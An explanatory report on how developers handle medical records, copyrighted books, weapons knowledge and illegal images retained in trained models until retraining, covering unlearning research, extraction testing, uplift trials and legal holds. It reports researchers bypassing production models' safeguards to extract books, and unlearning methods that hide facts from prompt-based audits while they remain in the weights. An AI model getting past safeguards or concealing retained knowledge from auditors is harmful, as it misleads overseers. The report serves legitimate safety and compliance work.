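# Handling hazardous or unlawful content in a trained AI model until it can be retrained

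## What a trained model retains and why removal often waits

A trained AI model retains part of the material it learned from. Sometimes that includes content its developer has no right to hold or would not want anyone to reach, such as a private person's records, the text of a copyrighted book, illegal images, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Developers often discover this only once the model is in use, when nobody can delete the content the way they would delete a file. The dependable remedy is retraining, which means training a new version on data that excludes the content. For a large model, this is very expensive and can be months away. The interim period is the time between discovering the content and replacing the model, during which the developer has to manage a model that still contains it.

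### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in, and out comes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. What the function computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, of which even a modest model has a few billion. They start out random. The developer feeds in a batch of training text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the prediction a little better. One such step is

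$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; x)$$

where θ is the whole set of weights, x the batch, L the prediction error, ∇L the direction in which that error climbs fastest, and η a small number that keeps the step short. Training is this step over and over, across trillions of tokens for the biggest models. Most of it happens in pretraining, on a huge general corpus; a shorter stage called fine-tuning then shapes the result with selected examples. Image models learn from pictures and captions by the same kind of step. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment, and the model that users eventually reach is one of those checkpoints.

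Suppose one of the training batches contained somebody's medical record. The training step on that batch changed a vast number of weights, each by a tiny amount. The size of those changes depended on the weights' existing values, and therefore on all the earlier training data, and every later step started from the changed weights. The model therefore has no separate record of that contribution that could be subtracted. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, calls each item's contribution "diffuse" and treats tracing it as an open research problem.

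Returning to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the record removes the record, along with everything the model learned afterwards. Yang and Yeung (2026) tried this on small models in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* and found that it also erased the facts they wanted to keep. Rollback makes sense mainly when the content entered late in training, such as during fine-tuning, because the developer then has to repeat only the last stage.

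### Memorised content and hazardous knowledge

Models can reproduce only a portion of their training material exactly or almost exactly, and this portion is called memorised content. Some of the best evidence on how models memorise it comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained pairs of language models, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. One model in each pair was trained only on the web text. The other was also trained on book passages, biographies and test questions that the researchers inserted at random, some once and some as many as 256 times.

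The models memorised more when the training data contained more copies of a text. The larger model needed fewer copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. In the 1-billion-weight models, text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, while text from the last quarter was retained better than text spread over the whole run. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller corpus, a questioner who already knew most of it could almost always get the 8-billion-weight model to supply the missing detail, but a questioner with only the name did much worse. The model could also memorise one fact from a document and not another, so a developer who sees a diagnosis leak cannot assume that the model has, or has not, memorised the address from the same record.

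Memorised content has a source text that a developer can look for in the training data, but hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone do serious harm, often has none. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school chemistry curriculum, from which a capable model could work out formulas for toxic molecules. Each lesson is harmless, and removing them all would ruin the model for its ordinary uses. A developer can remove the few documents that are dangerous in themselves, but deciding where to draw the line between these and ordinary material takes judgment and can't be left to an algorithm.

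### Removal and suppression

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word for both removal and suppression, and Bogen and colleagues' main contribution was to distinguish them. Removal ends the influence of given training data on the weights. Suppression keeps content out of the model's outputs but leaves it in the weights. One way to suppress content is an output filter, which is software outside the weights that blocks or alters an output before the model returns it. Another is extra training that makes the model less likely to produce some kind of answer.

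Filtering a model's output is not a substitute for removing data from the model, or vice versa. If a law requires a developer to remove somebody's data from a model, a filter probably won't satisfy it, however well it works. Removing data, in turn, may not stop the model from producing the same content. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something that looks very much like him, because people had shared their own holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a particular number even after the developer has deleted every document that contained it. A model that has lost a piece of information may also still reason with it if a user supplies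 it in a prompt.

Retraining, which the technical literature calls the "gold standard", is the gold standard only for removal. Bogen and colleagues think that in many disputes the parties really care about suppression. That seems right for a leaked phone number but wrong for child sexual abuse material, where they say removal may be necessary but not sufficient.

### What the tests of unlearning found

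Machine unlearning aims to avoid the wait for retraining by changing the finished model so that it loses the chosen content and keeps the rest. By the strict standard, unlearning is exact if the resulting weights have the same probability distribution as weights trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that giving the right answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard.

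Some designs do meet this standard. One splits the training data into shards, so that after a deletion the developer has to retrain only the part of the model trained on the affected shard. But the developer has to build the model that way from the start, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, calls such designs impractical for a model already trained and deployed.

The remaining methods are approximate. The crudest, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it, but this tends to damage the model's language in general. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works in a similar way but makes smaller changes as the unwanted answers become improbable. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted material and holds that activity steady on a sample of material to keep.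 Developers can run any of these methods in a small fraction of the time retraining takes, but the methods may not remove anything from the model.

The most realistic test is again Wei and colleagues', because their models picked up the content in pretraining, as a commercial model would, and because the twin that never saw the inserted texts provides a standard for successful removal. They took the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried three methods, including RMU, on half of the passages and biographies it had seen 256 times. They aimed to reduce the model's memory of that half to the clean twin's level without affecting the other half. No method succeeded at any setting they tried, because all three also weakened the model's memory of the texts they were meant to leave alone. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports similar damage to knowledge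 close to the target, which standard benchmarks fail to detect.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tests whether unlearning removes the targeted content or only hides it. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of these. Kaleem compared the results with a model that had never been trained on the 48 and with models rigged to retain them. In the rigged models, Kaleem applied unlearning only to the upper layers and froze the rest, which ensured that the facts were still inside.

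Questioning the models did not reliably distinguish the rigged ones from the unrigged one. Their answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Tests that examined the models' internals, or measured how readily further training restored the facts, scored between 0.65 and 1.00. An audit that only prompts a model and reads its replies can therefore pass a model that still holds all the facts.

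Kaleem then applied the tests that worked to models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and the results conflicted. A probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the city from the model's internal activity, did no better after NPO or RMU than on a model that had never learned the facts. Yet further training restored the facts much faster than it could have taught them to a model that had never learned them. On a scale where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the model that still knew the facts, the larger model scored between 0.70 and 0.84 after NPO and 3.2 after RMU. The RMU figure is weak evidence, since Kaleem used only one never-taught model for this comparison and warns that the scale is unstable, but it is hard to explain away the finding that unlearned models regain the facts faster.

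The unlearned models could also be recognized because every one of them made the true answer far less probable than the never-taught model did. A model that was never trained on facts about a person should have no tendency to rank that person's true birthplace below eleven other cities. Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung as having found the same thing, but their finding is closer to the opposite. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, drawn from five model families, they produced 820 unlearned candidates and compared them with models retrained without the facts. Candidates that passed the usual test, which reuses the wordings from training, still gave the forgotten facts about 17 times too much probability (2.82 nats) when the questions used new wordings. Their check for this kind of leftover knowledge rejected 77 to 87% of the candidates from methods that, like NPO, work by adjusting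 the prediction error on chosen text. The two results are reasonably consistent if such methods strongly suppress particular phrasings but only weakly suppress the fact itself.

Both studies used small models. Kaleem's had 124 million and 596 million weights, and Yang and Yeung's largest had 1.7 billion. Both also added their facts by further training a finished model, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found evidence that such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. They reported that when pretraining knowledge had been unlearned, later training could restore 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

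Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the strongest objection to these findings in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They show that some recovery tests give the model so much new information that they re-teach what they are meant to uncover, and that results vary widely between tasks. This is a fair objection, and it should lower confidence in any single percentage. It weakens Kaleem's result less, because re-teaching would also have raised the score of the model that was never taught the material.

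Hazardous knowledge is even harder to unlearn, since there may be no list of texts to forget. Researchers mostly measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Xu and colleagues describe a method that lowered a 7-billion-weight model's average score on the biology and security questions to 35.1%, where guessing would get 25%, while keeping at least 95% of its general ability. This usefully reduces what the model will answer, but as evidence of removal, it has the weakness that Kaleem exposed.

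Until the model is retrained, it is sensible to treat unlearning as a form of suppression. A developer may well want to use it, since it can lower the chance of a bad output within days. But no developer can yet show that unlearning has removed anything, partly because the methods are immature and partly because the convincing test is a comparison with a model that never saw the content, which the developer won't have until retraining is done. Yang and Yeung looked for a certificate that didn't require such a model. With fixed pass marks, even properly retrained models earned the certificate in only 1 of 45 cases, while a deliberate trick that merely hid the answers passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45.

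None of this applies to copies outside the weights. Many products let a model look things up in a document store or keep notes on past conversations. Ordinary deletion works on these stores if it reaches everything. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers deleted the original entries from such a memory but left the system's summaries of them. About a fifth of the planted secrets could still be recovered through the leakiest route. Deleting the summaries too reduced that to zero.

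### What retraining costs and how often it happens

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's running chart *The price of the frontier*, whose latest entry is from July 2026. Its figures come from the research group Epoch AI and cover hardware depreciation and electricity for the final run. They exclude the earlier experiments, which cost more. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released.

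The smaller number is the better guide to the cost of retraining, because a developer who repeats a run on corrected data already knows the recipe and doesn't have to pay to find it again. Small models are cheaper by orders of magnitude. The entire *Hubble* suite, well over a dozen models, took 200,000 hours of GPU time, or about 130 days on the 64-chip cluster its makers used.

Machine time may limit a large developer's retraining more than money does, because a repeat run occupies machines that would otherwise be training the next product. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 partly because using more would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. A company that limits the training of its flagship model to save time is unlikely to retrain an old one over one person's data, so corrections tend to wait for the next scheduled run.

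There is little public evidence on how long a developer goes between pretraining runs. Epoch AI counts notable models that came from a new training run above a given size. The first in its data to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend pointed to about 30 by the start of 2027. These counts cover the whole industry, so they are of little use for estimating the gap between one developer's runs. Release dates are also misleading, because a model with a new version number may be an old pretrained checkpoint with fresh fine-tuning, which still carries what it learned in pretraining.

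The interim period covers several steps. Developers have to find and remove every copy of the content in the training data, and this filtering is slow and imperfect. They then wait for computing time, retrain the model, fine-tune it and test its safety. Finally, they have to move customers off the old version, which CNIL suggests they may have to require in their contracts. The training run has a technical minimum length, but the wait for computing time depends mostly on the developer's priorities. A regulator who asks why a fix took seven months will want to know how much of that time was spent waiting for computing time.

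CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that a developer may retrain periodically and handle several people's requests together, and that the cost of retraining can make a request disproportionate. But European privacy law gives a developer one month to respond to a request, and two more if the matter is complex. If no retraining fits into that time, CNIL says the developer can consider filters until the next one.

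### Three cases

Three invented cases will serve as examples from here on.

In Case A, a language model repeats a private person's medical record when users ask about that person. The model is hosted, meaning that people can reach it only through servers belonging to the developer or a partner, so the developer holds the weights and can put software in front of them. The model answers 10 million requests a day and is 210 days from retraining. That wait is more than twice the three-month maximum for a European privacy request, and the model will answer 2.1 billion requests before it is replaced. If one request in a million drew out the record, strangers would see it ten times a day. The content has a source text, and retraining without that text would end its influence on the weights.

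Case B concerns the same model with the same 210 days to run. Testers find that it holds knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. The model has put this knowledge together from many sources, most of them ordinary science, and no single document accounts for it. Retraining may therefore not solve the problem, because a model retrained on nearly the same corpus may put the same knowledge together again. Leaking a medical record ten times a day seriously wrongs one person, but a single answer about biological weapons to the wrong user could do more harm than all of those leaks.

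In Case C, the developer of an image model discovers that the training data included images of child sexual abuse. Whatever the model now produces, the developer has used material that is illegal to possess, and copies may still be in the stored training set. Even a filter that caught every bad output would fix neither problem. Deleting the images and retraining would not guarantee that the model could no longer produce such images, because an image model generalises beyond the pictures it has seen.

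## Confirming what the model holds and how it can be reached

A complaint or screenshot shows what one person saw, but not whether the content is in the model's weights. In Case A, the product might have taken the medical record from a web page it looked up while answering, in which case retraining wouldn't fix the problem. The developer therefore spends the first few days reproducing the output, tracing it to its source and measuring how easily other people could get it.

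### Tracing the output to its source

To reproduce an output, staff need the exact prompt, the conversation before it, the date, the product the person was using and the model version. CNIL suggests that developers ask complainants for the prompts that produced the data. It also recommends a standing procedure with a list of carefully chosen prompts, so that nobody has to improvise for each complaint.

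A chat product may add passages from a document store, notes on past conversations, web search results and hidden instructions to the user's question before the model receives it. People can therefore blame the model for data that another component supplied. To check, staff can send the same prompt to the checkpoint with every other component switched off. If the data still appears, and the user hadn't pasted it into the prompt, it came from the weights. If it doesn't appear, staff can switch the components back on one at a time until it does. Each setting needs many tries because the model's output is partly random.

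If the source is a database, its operator has to delete the entry. CNIL points out that the operator may not be the company that supplied the model.

Staff should also repeat the test with the safety filters off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model released with different levels of safeguards. A biology question that gets a refusal from one might get a full answer from the other. Testing a single product can't establish what is in the weights, so the developer needs one result for the unfiltered model and another for each product built on it.

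### Memorised, guessed or invented

The bare model could correctly output that a named man of seventy takes tablets for high blood pressure even if his record was never in its training data, because many men of that age do. It could also generate a false claim, such as that someone is dead or a criminal. A false claim like this still does harm and the developer still has to deal with it, but there may be no training text to remove.

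If the developer still has the training data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person's data before testing the model. Searching a web-scale dataset by keyword is slow, so it helps to ask the person for the addresses of the pages concerned and to keep an index of the dataset's source addresses. Staff should count the copies they find, since a model memorises repeated text more readily, and note whether the text was used in pretraining or fine-tuning. Finding the record shows that the model could have memorised it. A developer who no longer has the training data can only test the model for the kinds of data it contained.

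Claiming that a model has memorised a text usually requires an exact or nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches are too often coincidence (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and of 5,000 from entries written after the data was collected, then checked whether it continued each passage word for word. With continuations of 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. With continuations of 50 tokens,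 the two figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A diagnosis is much shorter than 37 words, so in Case A the developer can't rely on length and has to make the comparison directly. The test needs a number N of control texts that were not in the training data but resemble the suspect text in source, format and length. Staff compute the probability that the model assigns to each control and to the suspect text, using prompts of the same form, and then work out

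$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text}}{N + 1}$$

A small value means a text from outside the training data would rarely rank so high. With 99 controls, the smallest possible value is 1 in 100, reached only if the real record outscores every control. For Case A, the controls could be records in the same format about invented patients. Real records from after the training cutoff would be a closer match, but the developer may have no right to use them.

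If the record doesn't pass, the weights may still contain it, and a different prompt might bring it out. In that case, CNIL advises telling the person that the model may have memorised their data.

Developers should apply the same standard to evidence that other people send them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of leading models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper objects that the study counts matches as short as five words, that its prompts included plot summaries about half as long as the passages sought, and that it had no controls. The researchers excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. But they collected 100 answers for each passage, so they compared each book with about 100 times its length in generated text, and some five-word matches were bound to turn up. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run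 to hundreds of words, are genuine. Prospective plaintiffs had already asked Cooper about citing the study in court, so developers may well receive claims based on figures like this one.

### What researchers have recovered from books

Some of the most detailed measurements of what models can reproduce come from books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). At ten-character intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as recovered if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000.

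Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. With a stricter threshold of 1 in 100, the recovered passages covered 91% of *Harry Potter* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who had sued Meta. The average rate does not show these differences, so a developer who receives a complaint about one document has to test that document. The researchers also ran the procedure on books published after the model's training data ended, and found only well-known quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices.

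Hosted models have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these keep memorised books in. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening and counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. A control novel, published after the models' training, yielded nothing. Their results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

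| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of the recovery run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request, while the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two. The table isn't a ranking, because the settings differed from model to model. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are old by now, but how the developers fared after being warned still matters for an interim period. The researchers told all four companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, after which the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

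### How many tries a clean test needs

The same prompt can leak on one try and not on the next. If each independent try has a probability p of leaking, then each has a probability 1 − p of coming back clean, and the probability of at least one leak in n tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If content appears in 1 of 1,000 answers, a tester has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once in 3,000 tries, but less than a 10% chance in 100 tries.

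| True rate of leaks | Chance of seeing one in 100 tries | Chance in 3,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | about 3 million |

By the same formula, a developer who sees no leaks in n tries can say with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000.

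In Case A the record comes out once in a million requests, so a tester sampling ordinary traffic would need about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of finding it. Asking only about the person concerned takes far fewer tries. Suppose 100 of the day's 10 million requests are about this person. Ten leaks a day is then a rate of 1 in 10, and 29 questions would give the same 95% chance. The developer should report both rates, because the second is the one that matters if somebody deliberately looks for the record.

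The arithmetic holds only if the tries are independent. If staff set the model to always pick the most likely next token, it will tend to give the same answer every time, and 3,000 tries will reveal little more than one. This setting can also hide leaks. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that a model produced on about one in six ordinary tries but never under this setting.

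Seeing a leak once takes far fewer samples than measuring its rate. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliably measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 100,000 samples. They also found that an older Llama model produced the exact wording of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* 14% of the time, and that counting just two near-copies as well raised the total to 36%. The developer should count near-copies too, because a medical record with one word changed is still a leak.

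Instead of sampling, a developer with the weights can run the suspect text through the model once, which takes less computation. Multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text after a given prompt. For near-copies, the same researchers devised a search that follows the most probable continuations and gives a minimum figure for the leak rate, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Users of a hosted model normally can't use either method, because the service doesn't show them the probabilities.

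This difference in access affects how much of the memorised content matters. In the matched-comparison study, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least probable passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At a thousand tries a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. On a hosted model, such passages can probably wait for retraining. On an open-weight model, ignoring them is less safe, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can search for improbable text instead of waiting for it to appear.

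### Testing for hazardous knowledge

In Case B there is no source text to match, so the developer has to find out how much the model would help someone do harm beyond what they could manage with a search engine, a difference researchers call uplift. Multiple-choice sets such as WMDP give a quick, rough indication, and specialists can then question the model at length with its filters off. Trials provide more direct evidence when they give one group the model and the internet, and a control group only the internet.

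Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using safe stand-ins. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

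So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any, and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who used AI to solve biology problems were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did better still, so a trial with novices may understate what a skilled user could get from them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work,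 which fits both results.

Both trials used models that are now well out of date, so a developer shouldn't use their results to clear a current model. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trials studied novices, who are a different kind of user, so the developer in Case B has to say whose uplift it is measuring.

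A smaller trial is faster but gives weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold, with no statistical test supporting either figure.

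Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer, in a trial with 20 participants and a single pathogen. The trial found no statistically significant difference, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty participants are too few to support that conclusion, just as 100 clean prompts are too few to rule out a leak. Comparing the two models is a reasonable way to decide how much releasing Beam would add to existing risk. But two equally dangerous models would also show no difference, so a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs a comparison group without AI.

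Hong and colleagues' laboratory work took 56 days, more than a quarter of the 210 days that the developer in Case B has to cover. Leaving the model unrestricted during such a trial would be hard to defend. The specialists' findings are enough to justify temporary controls, and a later trial can help the developer decide whether to loosen them.

### Illegal images

In Case C, nobody should try to reproduce the output. Asking the model for an image of child sexual abuse may create one, and in many countries making or keeping such an image is a crime whatever the purpose. A developer can't assume that safety testing is an exception. Where the law authorises particular people to test, the developer needs that authorisation before anyone starts.

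The developer can examine the training files instead. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from known illegal images. Software can hash every training file and compare the results with these lists, without anyone looking at a picture. Perceptual hashes are more useful than cryptographic ones for pictures gathered from the web, because they change little when someone resizes an image or alters a pixel, while a cryptographic hash changes completely. Outside researchers used perceptual hashes to find illegal images in LAION-5B, a public dataset. When the software reports a match, staff should leave the file unopened and get legal advice before copying, moving or deleting it.

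These lists cover only images already found and catalogued, so a search with no matches doesn't prove that the dataset is free of such images. It also doesn't show what the model can produce. If a model can produce adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, the developer should assume it could combine the two. Staff can still check the software that screens requests by running written requests through it with the image generator disconnected.

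### The record sheet

The developer should put the findings on one page that lawyers, engineers and managers can all use. Each entry needs a date, the name of whoever made it and the test that supports it. To show how easily users can reach the content, the developer should give a count and the test conditions, such as "4 leaks in 3,000 questions about the person, filters on", because "rare" is too vague. The list of where the weights are held has to include hosting partners, customers with their own copies, and backups.

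Some entries will stay open. For copyrighted text, for instance, a German court and an English one have reached opposite answers on whether a model itself contains an unlawful copy, as Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain. An entry marked "unknown" is better than a guess, since later decisions will rest on it. For the three cases, a first version might look like this:

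| | Case A: medical record | Case B: weapons knowledge | Case C: illegal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Memorised text with a known source | Hazardous knowledge from many sources | Illegal files in the training data; model's abilities untested |
| Legal status | Personal health data; deadline running if European privacy law applies | No single unlawful document; lawyers to check weapons and export rules | Illegal to possess the files; status of the weights needs legal advice |
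| Severity | Serious for one person, and repeated daily | Unlikely on any one day, but could kill many people | Grave harm to the children shown; new images possible |
| Ease of reach | 1 in a million of all requests; rate for questions about the person to be measured | Specialists obtained it with filters off; result with filters on to be added | Not tested by generation; assume the model can produce such images |
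| Who holds the weights | Developer and any hosting partner | Developer and any hosting partner | Unknown until the developer has checked downloads, customers and backups |

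## Preserving evidence when the content should be deleted

When a developer learns that its model holds something unlawful, deleting every copy can be a serious mistake. The checkpoint, training files and logs may be the only proof of what happened, and a developer that destroys them when it should expect a lawsuit risks losing the case for that reason alone. But keeping them may conflict with privacy law, and keeping some images is a crime.

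### How a legal hold works

A legal hold is a duty to keep material that may be evidence, and it suspends normal deletion. In US federal courts, the duty begins when a party knows that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know that it may be relevant to future litigation. This test comes from *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 appeals court decision that the publishers suing OpenAI cite in their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The duty can therefore begin before anyone sues. A lawyer's letter is enough to start it, and a developer that finds pirated books in its own training data should probably expect a claim even if it hasn't received a letter.

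The hold covers all material the company controls that is relevant to the likely claims, including material on a hosting partner's servers, but nothing else. The company's lawyers run the hold by sending written notices to staff who have relevant material, getting engineers to switch off automatic deletion, and later checking that both groups have complied. Switching off automatic deletion matters most, because a notice to staff won't stop a script that erases logs every 30 days. The hold ends when the lawyers release it in writing, normally once the case and any appeals are over and they expect no related claim. Ordinary deletion duties then apply again.

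Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do about lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have kept the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the party from relying on the remaining data. The court may impose harsher penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then tell jurors to presume that the missing material was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

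A developer that deletes a checkpoint can't replace it as evidence, because repeating the training run would give different weights. Overwriting the only copy with an "unlearned" version also destroys the evidence.

### What privacy law allows a developer to keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their data erased. Under Article 17(3)(e), this right does not apply to the extent that a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The exception covers only the needed data, so a developer that needs one checkpoint and a few hundred logs as evidence can't use it to keep everything else.

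Another exception covers data that a company is legally required to keep, but the requirement has to come from EU or member state law. A US court order doesn't qualify by itself, so a developer facing one has to show that it needs the data for a legal claim.

Article 18 provides a middle course called restriction. The company may store restricted data, but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public-interest reasons. People can ask for restriction instead of erasure if they need the data for their own legal claim. The patient in Case A might well do so, because deleting the evidence too early could leave them unable to prove the leak. The UK regulator has a similar idea of putting data "beyond use" while it awaits deletion.

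### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles and that ChatGPT repeated some of them to users. The second allegation made users' conversations evidence. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations, but within 30 days it erased "temporary" chats and any that users deleted. It also erased logs from its API, which businesses use to build on its models, after 30 days.

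The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve the model's outputs. OpenAI replied the next month that keeping every conversation indefinitely would be disproportionate and unworkable. A year later the Times and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep them all. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

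On May 13, 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order. Three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider but left it free to ask again.

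In its formal objection that June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people on the basis of a guess. The company already kept tens of billions of conversations, which it considered more than enough for a representative sample. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data was irrelevant to their claims. The remaining 0.006% of a billion conversations is still 60,000, which could be a lot of evidence in a copyright case.

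The publishers replied that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall had a reason to delete the conversation, so the surviving logs would understate the copying. OpenAI pointed out that they had no direct evidence of this. But the large sample of surviving conversations that OpenAI offered couldn't settle the question either, because finding out whether the deleted conversations were different requires keeping some of them for comparison. Wang endorsed an OpenAI proposal to do roughly that, and kept the preservation order in force in the meantime. On June 26 District Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place, calling the publishers' theory a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

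A court order required OpenAI to store private conversations that it had promised to delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company kept the data in a separate secure system, let only a small, audited legal and security team open it, and barred any use except to meet legal obligations. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or businesses whose contracts meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations.

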